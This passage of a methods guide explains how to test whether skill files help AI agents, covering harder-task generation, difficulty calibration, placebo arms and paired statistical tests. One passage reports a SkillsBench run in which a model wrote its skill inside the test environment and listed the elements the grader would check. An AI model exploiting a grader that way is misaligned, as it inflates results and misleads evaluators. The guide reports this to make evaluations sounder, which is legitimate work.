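1. The program finds a large gap and takes its midpoint as the target difficulty.
2. It picks the four tasks closest to the target.
3. A language model writes four variants of each, with up to 16 nearby tasks and their difficulties as examples.
4. GPT-5.4 checks the reference answers, and the program discards variants with wrong ones.
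5. The models from the original calibration attempt the remaining variants, and the program estimates each variant's difficulty from the results.
6. The program repeats steps 2 to 5, now with the new variants as possible starting points, for up to eight rounds or until one is within 0.01 of the target.
7. At least three human experts review the closest variant.

Adding three tasks to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. The average reduction was 33%, close to the 35% that tasks placed exactly at the midpoints of the gaps would achieve. A simpler method that generated the same number of variants without using the difficulty results averaged an 18% reduction. GPT-5.4 caught a wrong answer in one of the 24 tasks first selected, and the experts accepted all 24 final tasks. That error rate applies only to the best variant for each gap, not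 to all the variants the program generated.

The researchers then tested whether filling a gap reveals an improvement. They fine-tuned three models, each to do better in the region of one gap, and compared scores on a 30-task mathematics test before and after. The original tests detected none of the improvements. With one BenchFill task added, all three became statistically significant, with gains of 2.4 to 3.7 points. But for one task in 31 to raise the average that much, the model's success rate on it must have risen by about 72 to 100 points. A well-placed task can therefore reveal an improvement that the others miss, but improvement on one task is weak evidence of improvement across a range of difficulty.

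BenchFill suits short questions better than agent tasks. Eight rounds can produce 128 variants for one gap, and testing 12 models once on each variant takes 1,536 runs. Ndzomga reports a median cost of $3.26 per agent run, so this would cost about $5,000.

### A harder task for a statistics skill

A skill file for statistical analysis might contain instructions to find out where the data came from, check whether the observations are independent, choose a suitable method, and report the uncertainty. The old tasks specify the procedure, such as a t-test on two columns, which the model can run without help.

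A better task is to decide whether a new appointment system shortens waiting times. Six clinics used the new system and six kept the old one, and the data cover 20 patients from each clinic. Patients at the same clinic tend to have similar waits, so an ordinary t-test on the 240 patients overstates the evidence. It gives t = 2.6 and p = 0.01. If the correlation between waits at the same clinic is 0.1, the true standard error is larger by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.1), or 1.7. Then t falls to about 1.5, and with only 12 clinics p rises to about 0.16.

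The code for this analysis is barely longer than before. The task is hard because the model has to notice the grouping, which the skill file is meant to make it do. The table shows how each common way of making tasks harder could either test the skill or only add confusion.

| Method | Tests the skill | Only adds confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Expert writing | A statistician supplies a real study that analysts often get wrong | The wording hides a trick |
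| Longer tasks | Patients return several times, so visits are grouped as well | The model must first format ten unrelated charts |
| Added constraints | There are few clinics, which rules out some methods | The model may not use a standard statistics library |
| Less guidance | The request doesn't name a method | The request doesn't identify the column with waiting times |
| New domains | Pupils in schools replace patients in clinics | The answer depends on chemistry the skill doesn't cover |
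| Automatic rewriting | A model changes the correct analysis, then writes a matching request | A model adds irrelevant columns |

Experts can aim a task at a particular mistake, but their time is scarce. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that the task writer has to work near the limit of human ability in the field, anticipate what models will still find difficult, and supply an answer that others can verify. In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe four such tasks from their own research in materials science and biology, each paired with the skill the expert uses for it. In one, the agent estimates how fast oxygen moves through a solid by fitting a curve to measurements. The fit can converge and still be wrong, so the agent also has to judge whether to trust it. SkillBuffBench has no results yet.

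Experts can also make a task too hard. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that a new benchmark start with leading models scoring between 0.1% and 10%, so that it lasts. This is reasonable for a public benchmark but wasteful for a team that wants to test a scaffold now. A gain of one unit of log-odds raises a baseline score of 1% only to 2.7%, compared with a rise from 39% to 63%.

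Making tasks longer is easier to automate. *Automating Benchmark Design* (2025) describes a method that adjusts a task's settings, such as the size of a grid and the number of moves in a spatial puzzle, until the model's score is close to a chosen target. In *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), Keren, Calderon and colleagues generated tasks for customer-service agents. They found that success was 30% lower on the half that needed longer sequences of tool calls, and 43% lower on the half with more calls that change records instead of only reading them.

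But extra steps can hide the skill's effect. Suppose the skill raises the chance of getting the key step right from 50% to 90%, a gain of 40 points. If the model must also complete ten unrelated steps, each with a 95% chance of success, it gets through all ten only 60% of the time, and the gain on the whole task shrinks to 24 points.

New domains help when they contain procedures the model hasn't learned. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without expert-selected skills. The skills added 28.8 points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering, although the baselines were similar (42.0% and 37.6%). Li, Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to how much specialized procedure the models had already seen in training. Each task came with skills written for its kind of work, so a general statistics skill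 might add much less in an unfamiliar science.

An easy way to find out why a task is hard is to add one sentence to it containing the knowledge the skill should supply. In the clinic example, that knowledge is that patients from one clinic are not independent. If the model then succeeds, the missing knowledge caused the failure and the skill has a chance to help. If it still fails, something else makes the task hard. The hinted version is only a diagnostic, and the team should leave it out of the final test.

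### Generated tasks and how often they fail

Language models can write many harder tasks, but some will be invalid. *BenchEvolver* (2026) presents a program that reduces this problem by changing the solution first. The program takes a solved programming problem, alters the reference solution so that the old method no longer works, and then writes a new problem statement and tests to match.

In one example, the original problem is to count the lists that have the same differences between neighboring numbers as a given list, with every number within set limits. Each valid list is the given list with a single constant added to every number, so the solver only has to find where several intervals overlap. The new version replaces subtraction with XOR, an operation on the binary digits of two numbers. The valid choices then no longer form one interval, so the solver needs a different algorithm.

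With GPT-5.4-mini as the writer, 97.7% of the problems accepted under the full method were valid, compared with 79.3% when the model wrote the statement first. Across all the writer models, validity with the full method was 90% to 98% for competition programming and 89% to 98% for scientific programming. These figures are estimates because another language model judged validity after the program's own checks.

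On the hard set, the average success rate of eight models fell from 87.0% on the original problems to 45.7% on the new versions. Programming experts who did not know which problems were new rated the new ones clearer than the originals, at 4.83 against 4.45 out of 5, so confusing wording doesn't seem to explain the drop. The researchers kept only 64 of the 90 new problems for their final benchmark, removing those that had low quality scores, were too easy, or were almost never solved.

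Choosing problems because particular models fail them can also distort comparisons. The program accepted hard problems based on how often GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed them. GPT-5.4 had led Qwen 3.7 Max by 20 points on the originals but trailed it by nine on the new versions. Selection may explain part of this reversal, though the score of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no role in the selection, fell even further than GPT-5.4's. A team should therefore rerun the baseline after choosing its tasks.

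Keren and colleagues' method starts with a plausible sequence of tool calls and builds a customer request and a database around it. It then makes the customer less clear or less cooperative and adds misleading records, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats. Generating 278 tasks cost $725. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 72% and 94% on the original tasks and between 34% and 61% on the new ones.

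Much of that drop came from the second stage, which cut success by 36% to 55% in the version the researchers adopted. Unclear requests and misleading records are a fair test of a scaffold that makes a booking agent confirm details, but they would be mostly a distraction in a test of the statistics skill.

To check validity, Keren and colleagues had an agent attempt each task with partial hints from the solution, and discarded the tasks it failed. They tested the check on older tasks whose faults were already known. Of the retail tasks that passed, 97% were valid, but only nine of the 86 tasks were invalid to begin with. The published figures imply that about two of those nine passed. If half of a new batch were invalid, about a fifth of the tasks that passed the same check would be invalid. The final benchmark has further support, because the researchers examined all 15 tasks that no agent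 had solved and found them valid, and every other task had been solved at least once.

### What to check before accepting a task

Each task needs a reference solution that passes every test, as Li and colleagues require before accepting a task into SkillsBench. A passing solution doesn't show that the written request is complete, because the person who wrote the solution knows what the request was meant to say. *BenchEvolver* therefore adds a solver that sees only the problem statement. In the clinic example, a second statistician should be able to reach an acceptable answer from the request and the data, without the skill file.

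The grader must accept other correct answers and reject tempting wrong ones. For the clinic task, it should accept both a model that includes a term for each clinic and a comparison of clinic averages, even though their p-values will differ slightly. It should reject an answer that uses the ordinary t-test, however well the answer is written. In one task that Dong and colleagues designed, the agent identifies a crystal from a diffraction pattern, and a good fit to the wrong crystal structure gets no credit. On some of their other tasks, the right answer is that the data don't support a conclusion.

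The scaffold must not contain the answer. SkillsBench rejects skills that contain file names, constants, expected outputs or exact commands from a task. A skill file may tell the model to check whether observations come in groups, but if it names the column that identifies the clinic and gives the command to run, the comparison measures copying. The request must not reveal the method either. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) requires the model that generates its requests to confirm that each one states the goal without the steps and doesn't name the skill.

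The team should estimate each task's difficulty by having several unrelated models attempt it without the skill file. It should not use the skill's gain to decide which tasks to keep. Suppose a skill raises success from 50% to 60% on every task, and the team runs each task once with it and once without. On average, 30% of tasks will change from failure to success, 20% will change from success to failure, and half will give the same result twice. If the team discards the unchanged half, the measured gain rises from 10 points to 20.

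Li and colleagues used a filter of this kind. They kept 87 of 400 submissions, and one reason for rejecting a task was that skills made no measurable difference to the results. Their reviewers tried each task with several agents, which reduces the effect of chance. But the tasks they kept were still ones on which skills were likely to matter, so their average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates the gain on ordinary work.

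### Placing new tasks on the old scale

The team needs a common scale to compare the skill file's gain on the new tasks with its gain on the old test, but not to measure the new gain alone. Separate calibrations have different zero points, but an anchor task, which appears in both tests, can join the scales.

Suppose the team keeps four old tasks and recalibrates them with the new ones. Both calibrations use the same log-odds unit, but the zero point has moved.

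| Anchor task | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty in the new calibration | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −3.1 | 2.1 |
| B | 0.2 | −1.8 | 2.0 |
| C | 1.1 | −1.0 | 2.1 |
| D | 1.7 | −0.3 | 2.0 |

The average difference is 2.05, so the team adds 2.05 to every difficulty from the new calibration. A new task with a difficulty of 1.6 therefore has a difficulty of 3.65 on the old scale. A model with an ability of 3.2 should solve it 39% of the time, and a skill file that adds one unit of ability should raise that to 63%. On an old task of difficulty 0, the same file would raise success only from 96% to 98.5%. A gain of about 24 points on the new task and a gain of about 2.5 points on the old one would therefore both fit the same one-unit effect.

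A single anchor is risky because any error in its estimated difficulty shifts the difficulty of every new task by the same amount. With 12 test-takers in each calibration and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the shift is about 0.82 with one anchor and 0.2 with 16. Anchors from a saturated test make the shift less precise because strong models solve nearly all of them. If success in the new calibration averages 96%, the standard error with 16 anchors rises to about 0.4. The new calibration should therefore include some weaker models that still fail the old tasks fairly often.

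A single constant also can't correct a difference between two scales that grows with difficulty. *Rating the Raters* (2026) used one shared item to join a scale based on human ratings of comments to one based on language models' ratings. The other items stayed in the same order, but the scales diverged at the severe end. Several shared items spread over a range of difficulties would show a team whether its own scales diverge this way, though only within that range.

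The models taking the tests can provide the link instead. Li and colleagues, who built the adaptive test ATLAS, calibrated a large benchmark in parts and joined the parts through the models, since every model had answered every question. BenchFill similarly holds the models' abilities fixed and estimates only the new task's difficulty. For example, if models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3.2 each attempt a new task ten times and solve it one, three and five times respectively, its difficulty is about 3.1, the value at which the expected total number of successes matches the nine observed.

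New tasks can be placed on the old scale using the results of models whose abilities were estimated from the old test. This avoids the need for anchor tasks, but it requires the same model versions and harness as before, and it carries over any error in the old ability estimates. If a model solved every task on the old test, its estimated ability depends on the prior, and so does the difficulty of any new task placed using that model's results.

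### Drifting and leaked anchors

Anchors work only if their difficulty relative to other tasks stays the same. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) compared question difficulties estimated from 99 early models and 606 recent ones. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.832, below the maximum of 0.967 that measurement error alone would have allowed. The study also compared models of similar ability from the Llama family and three others, and flagged between 30% and 45% of the questions as easier for one family than for the other. A team that joins scales across generations or families of models can therefore expect the relative difficulty of some anchors to differ.

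An anchor leaks when its answer reaches the training data of newer models. Suppose this makes task D look two units easier in the new calibration, at −2.3 instead of −0.3. The difference between its old and new difficulty rises from 2.0 to 4.0, and the average difference over the four anchors rises from 2.05 to 2.55. This makes every new task look half a unit harder than it is, and every model in the new calibration half a unit more able. A task that belongs at 3.65 moves to 4.15, and the predicted success rate on it for a model with an ability of 3.2 falls from 39% to 28%.

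In this case the team can spot the problem, because one difference is 4.0 and the others are close to 2. It can drop task D or use the median difference, which is 2.1. But if all four anchors have leaked equally, the differences will still be close together, so the team won't be able to tell from them that the new tasks are placed two units too high.

Comparing a task's original wording with a paraphrase can reveal such leaks. According to *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), a model that has the skill should do equally well on both versions, while one that has memorized the task will do better on the original. The paper finds that contamination rarely changes how models rank. Even so, a leak can raise the baseline so far that the scaffold has little left to improve. The team should keep some anchors unpublished and, before each new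 calibration, run paraphrases of any that have been public.

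## Running the comparison with and without the scaffold

Once the harder tasks are ready, the team can repeat its comparison by running each task with and without the skill file. This shows whether the file changed the score, but not whether its content caused the change or whether people who install it alongside a hundred others would get the same benefit. To answer those questions, the team needs extra conditions, which experimenters call arms.

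### Four arms

| Arm | What the agent has besides the task |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No skill file |
| Supplied | The right skill file, chosen by a person |
| Library | Many skill files, with the right one among them |
| Placebo | A file of the same length and form without the useful content |

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Supplied minus nothing | The whole effect of having the file |
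| Supplied minus placebo | The effect of the file's content |
| Placebo minus nothing | The effect of extra text |
| Library minus supplied | The loss from having to find the file |
| Library minus nothing | What people with that library gain |

Suppose the model scores 40% with nothing added, 43% with the placebo, 58% with the file supplied and 49% with the library. Supplying the file adds 18 points, three from the extra text and 15 from the file's content. Having to find the file in the library lowers the score by nine points, so people with that library gain nine points over having nothing added.

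An evaluator can supply the file either by loading all of it into the model's context with a command or by installing it and letting the agent decide whether to open it. Loading it tests the content alone, while installing it also tests the description that is supposed to make the agent open the file. The team should choose one method and use it for the placebo too. If the agent sees only descriptions, it will rarely open an irrelevant file, so the placebo arm will differ little from the arm with no file.

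### What placebos have shown

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) used a placebo skill file that gave advice about office supplies and matched the real ones in length. The pass rate was 68.3% with no skill, 67.5% with the data-science skills and 66.9% with the placebo. The placebo result makes it unlikely that the skills' content was useful but the longer context canceled the benefit, because the real skills beat the placebo by only 0.6 points (95% interval −2.2 to 3.4).

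*SkillCenter* (2026), which presents a large skill library, compares three skills found by keyword search with three irrelevant skills of similar length. The retrieved skills never did better than the irrelevant ones. On separate tasks whose conventions appeared only in a skill, supplying that skill made a decisive difference, but only for models that didn't already know the conventions.

A placebo with irrelevant content doesn't control for general advice. A statistics skill might help only because it includes an instruction to check the answer. To test this, the team could write a placebo that keeps the general advice but leaves out the statistical procedures.

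The way a skill presents its content may also matter. In *SkillJuror*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept each skill's content fixed and compared one long file with a short main file that pointed to supporting files. With the split version, agents averaged 3.85 skill resources per run instead of 1.18, and they passed 17 more of 410 runs. The change in behavior is clear, but the 4-point difference in passes could be due to chance. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a larger design that compares no skill, the original skill, and four rewrites ranging from abstract principles to checklists.

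### Keeping everything else the same

The arms should differ only in the scaffold. Dong and colleagues hold fixed the model version, the harness, the time limit, the sampling settings, the tools, the prompt, the input files, the grader, the limits on steps and tokens, and the layout of the working, cache and memory folders.

Memory needs particular care because many harnesses save notes between sessions. If a run without the skill can read notes from an earlier run with it, the skill's procedure leaks into the baseline. Repeated runs are also not independent when later ones can learn from earlier ones. Dong and colleagues therefore start each main run in a new session with a new workspace and separate memory, and they test the effect of memory as a separate factor.

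The team should also run all arms during the same period, ideally alternating between them. In *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), some runs without skills were older than the runs with them, so the researchers could not rule out that the hosted model had changed in between.

Runs that fail because of a network fault or a crashed server should be handled the same way in every arm, such as by rerunning them all. A timeout should instead count against the skill if reading the skill used up time that the agent needed for the task.

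### Checking that the agent loaded the skill

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, published in January 2026, describes a skill that agents often left unused. Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, gave coding agents a skill containing documentation for new Next.js functions that the models had not seen in training. The agents did not open the skill in 56% of cases, and the pass rate was 53% both with and without it.

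When Vercel added an instruction to use the skill, the agent opened it more than 95% of the time and the pass rate rose to 79%. The first comparison alone would have suggested that the documentation was useless. Agents did better when told to explore the project before opening the skill than when simply told that they must open it.

Vercel also put a compressed index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, a file that the agent always has in context, and the pass rate reached 100%. This doesn't prove that always-present text is better than a skill, because the index and the skill also differed in content. Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports that by March 2026 several models scored 100% with AGENTS.md on a suite of 21 tasks, so that suite can no longer measure what a better file would add for them.

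Evaluators should record whether the agent opened the skill in each run, but they should not drop the runs in which it didn't. In SkillsBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the OpenHands harness opened a supplied skill in 54% of runs. It passed 69% of those runs and, going by the published totals, about 34% of the others. Evaluators can't credit the skill with the whole difference, because the agent chose when to open it and the two groups contain different tasks.

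Comparing runs in which a model opened skills with runs in which it opened none can bias the result in either direction. In *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, Song and Wei (2026) gave two Claude models a library of 102 skills. Haiku 4.5 passed 26% of the runs in which it opened only helpful skills and 7% of those in which it opened none. Sonnet 4.6 passed 58% of the runs in which it opened only helpful skills and all 26 in which it opened none, probably because it skipped the skills on tasks that were easy for it. This comparison would make the skills look useful for Haiku and harmful for Sonnet.

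The main comparison should include every run in its assigned arm. If the agent often did not open the file, the team can measure the effect of its content in a separate arm that loads the file by command.

### SkillsBench

SkillsBench is the broadest of these comparisons. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, three times with expert-selected skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points.

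The average obscures large differences between tasks. In one task, agents had to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without the skill, they improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of runs. With the skill, which named the standard method used by the US Geological Survey and gave the function calls for it, they passed 68.5%.

On 13 of the 87 tasks, the pass rate was lower with the skills. Li and colleagues read the logs and found skills that prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure, displaced a better approach, or pointed the agent to software it could not debug. These explanations are plausible, but the losses were small. Each task had 54 runs per arm, so the largest drop, 7.4 points, amounts to four runs. Chance could easily produce a drop of that size on one task, and is even more likely to produce one somewhere among 87.

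For three of the combinations, the researchers also had the model write its own skills before attempting the task, and the scores fell below the baseline.

| Harness and model | No skill | Self-written skills | Expert-selected skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

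Several possible reasons appear in the logs. With Codex and Gemini CLI, agents never looked at the self-written skills in 10 of the 12 runs examined. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes left no time for the task itself. In another case, the model wrote a skill that wrongly gave the measurements as millimeters and applied an unneeded conversion factor of 1,000. The agent followed it and submitted a mass that was wrong by about that factor. The clearest success came from a leak, in which the model had written its skill inside the test environment and listed the elements that the grader would check.

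The result is therefore weak evidence that models can't write useful skills. An unopened file also seems unlikely to lower a score by 11 points, so these runs may have differed from the baseline in some other way. The researchers chose to examine extreme cases, which may not represent the rest.

SkillsBench had no placebo arm, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that extra context could explain part of the gain. Extra context alone can hardly explain the gain on the flood task, because irrelevant text would not have supplied the method. Tasks with the longest skills also gained only 0.7 points on average, compared with 19.0 for tasks with the shortest, though the longest group had five tasks. The missing placebo matters more when the gain is small.

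Task selection probably inflates the average more. The reviewers dropped tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance, and chose skills from the top quarter of a quality scale. The 16.6 points are best read as the gain from good skills on tasks selected to need them.

### Public skills for software engineering

In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found almost no average gain from adding skills. They took 98 public skills for software engineering and had a language model write ten tasks for each, based on what the skill claimed to teach. Four combinations of model and harness attempted every task once with the skill and once without, giving 3,920 pairs. The average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. A command loaded each skill in full, so a model's failure to open the skill files can't explain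 the small gain.

To judge each skill, Han and colleagues averaged each task's change in score over the four combinations, then ran a sign-flip test on the ten resulting changes. If a skill has no effect, each change is as likely to be positive as negative. The test goes through all 1,024 ways of assigning signs to the ten changes and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the real one. If fewer than 5% do, the effect is statistically significant.

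By this test, four skills helped, two hurt, and 92 had no significant effect. Chance alone would produce up to about five significant results in 98 tests at the 5% level, so six is not many. At least two of the effects still look real. A skill for the configuration library Viper added 17.7 points and improved scores in all four combinations. Agents used the library in all 40 runs with the skill and in only 20 of the 40 without it. A skill for asynchronous Python programming lowered scores by 17.0 points, with similar losses in every combination.

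Some other losses had a clear cause. One task required four files in a folder named "ci", but the skill's template put such files in a different folder. The agent followed the template and failed 14 of the 16 checks, all of which it had passed without the skill.

The 92 other skills may still have effects. A comparison on ten tasks can miss a moderate gain, and in a third of all pairs both runs passed every check, so the skill could not have raised the score. Han and colleagues state that their label "Ineffective" doesn't mean a zero effect. Showing that an effect is negligible would require an equivalence test.

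They also conclude that a skill's value depends on the model and harness. The same skill's gains in different combinations were almost uncorrelated, and 40 of the 98 skills helped in one harness but hurt in another running the same model. But if most true effects are near zero and each task has one run per arm, chance would produce much the same pattern. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same SkillsBench skills helped some combinations and hurt others on 32 of 87 tasks, but some of those reversals must also be due to chance. A skill for the testing tool Vitest is a better example. It added 41 points for GPT-5.4-mini in Codex, which installed the necessary software in only four of ten runs without the skill. The other combinations already installed the software in nine or ten runs, and they showed little or no consistent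 gain.

The gap between 16.6 points and 0.3 partly reflects how the studies chose their skills and tasks. Li and colleagues chose strong skills and tasks that responded to them, while Han and colleagues tested public skills without requiring the tasks to show a difference. Many of the public skills also cover common programming tools that models can already use. A team can expect a result like SkillsBench's only if its file contains procedures the model lacks.

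### Finding the skill in a large library

Supplying the right skill means the agent doesn't have to choose one, as it would in real use. Song and Wei measured how having to choose affects the pass rate. They began with SkillsBench tasks on which each supplied skill raised the pass rate by at least four points, then added skills from other tasks. Compared with having only the helpful skills, the pass rate fell by 8 points with a library of 52 skills, 14 points with 102, and 21 points with 202.

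They split the loss into two parts by looking at which skills the agent opened. One part comes from opening the wrong skill or none at all. The other comes from doing worse after making the same choice, perhaps because the long list of descriptions distracts the model. With 202 skills, the first part accounted for 14 of the 21 points lost (95% interval 6 to 26). The second accounted for 7 points, but its interval of −13 to 25 is too wide to rule out harm from a longer context.

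The two models went wrong in different ways. The share of runs in which Haiku opened no skills rose from 19% to 66%. Sonnet usually kept using skills, but with 202 available, it opened at least one unhelpful skill in 14% of runs. On a task that involved counting coins in a video, agents chose a skill for extracting video frames instead of the ones meant for the task.

The study includes only tasks on which the skills helped, so the 21 points don't describe the average task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar decline on SkillsBench as conditions became more realistic. In the hardest condition, where the agent had to search a large collection that no longer contained the expert-selected skills, the pass rate fell close to the baseline with no skills. A team that plans to add its file to an existing library should use that library in the test.

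SkillBuffBench is meant to measure all of this in one experiment. It combines three skill conditions (nothing, supplied and library) with memory on or off, four harnesses and 11 models. Running each combination three times on each of four tasks gives 3,168 runs. Every model runs in every harness, so the design can separate the model's effect from the harness's. Dong and colleagues have not yet published results. The experiment has no placebo arm. Four tasks are also too few for general conclusions about skills, although the researchers plan to add more.

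### Tasks fixed and tasks broken

Once the runs are complete, the team should compare the arms task by task. A task is fixed if the model fails it without the file and passes it with the file, and broken if the reverse happens. With one run per arm,

gain = (tasks fixed − tasks broken) / number of tasks

If the file has no effect, a task whose outcome changes is equally likely to be fixed or broken. McNemar's exact test computes how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, of which eight are fixed and one is broken. Nine coin tosses split at least that unevenly 3.9% of the time, so p is 0.039. The test doesn't use the 11 tasks whose outcomes stayed the same.

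| Fixed | Broken | p |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |

If the skill file fixed two tasks and broke one, taking the score from 96 to 97, the result is no evidence that the file helps. Three changed results can't split more evenly than two to one, so p is 1. The model failed only four tasks without the file, so even a file that fixed all four and broke none would give a p of 0.125, which is not significant.

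Larger gains can also rest on few tasks. Vercel's published percentages all fit a suite of 19 tasks. If the suite had that many, the rise from 53% to 79% was a net gain of five tasks. At best the skill fixed five tasks and broke none, which gives a p-value of 0.063 if each task counts once, just missing the 5% threshold. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) reports comparisons that also missed the threshold because only five outcomes changed, even though all five favored the same side.

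For this reason, *NeutronGym* (2026) gives the number of changed outcomes next to each p-value, so that readers can see how few cases a difference may rest on. It runs more than a dozen tests and treats only results with p below 0.001 as confirmed. A team with four arms also has to account for multiple tests, since it could make six comparisons and report the best one. It should name its main comparison before the runs begin.

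### How many tasks the comparison needs

Suppose the team wants to detect a rise from 96% to 98% and expects the file to fix 3% of tasks and break 1%. Write F and B for these shares. A task's change is +1 if the file fixes it, −1 if the file breaks it, and 0 otherwise. The average change is F − B, or 0.02, and its variance is

F + B − (F − B)² = 0.04 − 0.0004 = 0.0396

With n tasks, the standard error of the gain is √(0.0396 / n). A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To get such a result 80% of the time (80% power), the true gain must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that, or 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives

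n = 2.8² × 0.0396 / 0.02² ≈ 780

The exact test is slightly stricter and needs somewhat more. The table applies the same formula to other cases.

| Change in score | Fixed | Broken | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% to 98% | 2% | 0% | 385 |
| 96% to 98% | 3% | 1% | 780 |
| 96% to 98% | 4% | 2% | 1,170 |
| 96% to 97% | 2% | 1% | 2,350 |
| 40% to 58% | 35% | 17% | 120 |

The last row shows the benefit of harder tasks. Going from 40% to 58% is about the same shift in log-odds as going from 96% to 98%, but it takes less than a sixth as many tasks to detect. *PEAR* (2026) explains in its power analysis that the power of McNemar's test depends on the number of tasks whose outcome changes, not the total number. Only about 31 of the 780 easier tasks would change outcome.

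Using the same tasks in both arms also requires fewer runs. With different tasks in each arm, detecting a rise from 96% to 98% would take about 1,140 tasks per arm. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that, across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, the standard formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many tasks as the paired test.

### What repeated runs can replace

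Running each task several times reduces the noise from run to run, but it doesn't show how the file would do on tasks outside the test. With n tasks and R runs of each task in each arm,

variance of the gain = (variance of the true effect between tasks + run-to-run variance / R) / n

Running each task more times reduces only the run-to-run part of the uncertainty. How much this helps depends on why outcomes change. Suppose the model always passes 90% of tasks, and the file raises its success rate on the other 10% from 60% to 80%. A single run per arm would show about 3% of tasks fixed and 1% broken. The result would look the same if the file permanently fixed 3% of tasks and broke 1%, but with many runs per task, the two cases would require very different numbers of tasks.

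| Runs per task in each arm | Tasks needed if outcomes vary by chance | Tasks needed if changes are permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 860 | 780 |
| 5 | 230 | 780 |
| Unlimited | 70 | 780 |

Running each task five times cuts the number of tasks needed by almost three-quarters if outcomes vary by chance between runs, though the total number of runs rises from about 1,700 to 2,300. This is worthwhile when tasks are hard to write but easy to run. If the scaffold changes a task's outcome the same way every time, repeating the runs gains nothing. A pilot with a few runs per task would show which case is closer to the truth.

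With repeated runs, the team should average the results for each task in each arm, subtract one average from the other, and apply a sign-flip test to the differences. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, which uses five runs per task and arm, also pairs results by task rather than by run, because the third run with a skill has no special connection to the third run without it.

Counting every run as a separate task makes a result look more certain than it is. Li and colleagues calculated the confidence intervals for their SkillsBench scores as if the 261 runs in each arm were independent, but these were three runs of each of 87 tasks. For a score near 50%, their method gives a margin of about 6 points. If the three runs of each task always agreed, the margin would be 10.5 points, so the correct margin is somewhere between the two.

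Repeated runs can fully replace new tasks only when the team cares about nothing beyond the tasks in its test. For example, a company that produces the same ten reports every month can learn what it needs by testing on those ten many times. But a team that wants to recommend its skill file for statistical analysis in general needs to test more kinds of analysis.

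## Deciding whether the scaffold is useful, useless or untested

If the skill file fixed two of the 100 tasks and broke one, its one-point gain has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −2.4 to +4.4 points. This range includes harm, no effect, and a gain large enough to remove all four of the model's failures. A team that deletes the file as useless because the improvement wasn't significant is discarding a file whose usefulness is still untested.

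Very small tests leave the same uncertainty even when there is room to improve. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of agents that have to obey policies, compared agents on 15 tasks in six variants. In four of the six, the interval was too wide to rule out a loss of ten points. Of two variants of the same configuration, one scored 13.3 points above the baseline and the other 13.3 points below it. The paper leaves the question unresolved and estimates that answering it would take ten to a hundred times as many tasks.

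### Testing for the absence of an effect

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the scaffold has no effect, and a small test will rarely contradict it. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is large enough to matter. The team then has to show that it isn't, which is why *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes the method as shifting the burden of proof. The usual version, known as two one-sided tests or TOST, has four steps:

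1. Before the runs, the team sets a margin m, the smallest effect that would matter.
2. It tests whether the gain is above −m, at the 5% level.
3. It tests whether the gain is below +m, at the 5% level.
4. If both tests succeed, it concludes that the effect is smaller than the margin in either direction.

This is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −m and +m. For the skill file, that interval runs from −1.8 to +3.8 points. It fits inside a margin of five or four points, but not three.

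The results therefore establish "equivalence within five points" even though they are compatible with a file that removes nearly every failure. With a baseline of 96%, no file could raise the score by five points, so only a harmful file could have a true effect outside that margin. Adding tasks doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the model solves 480 of 500 tasks, and a scaffold fixes 15 of the 20 failures and breaks nothing. The gain is three points, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 4.3, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.00006. The scaffold still counts as equivalent to no scaffold, because the whole interval lies within the five-point margin.

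Both verdicts are correct, because one is about whether there is an effect and the other is about whether it exceeds the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, is a real example. Four models' scores differed detectably between the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, but all 12 models tested for equivalence passed at the study's margin of ten points.

A saturated test also makes equivalence cheap to establish. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of tasks, developed for comparing compressed models with their originals:

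n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / m)² × d

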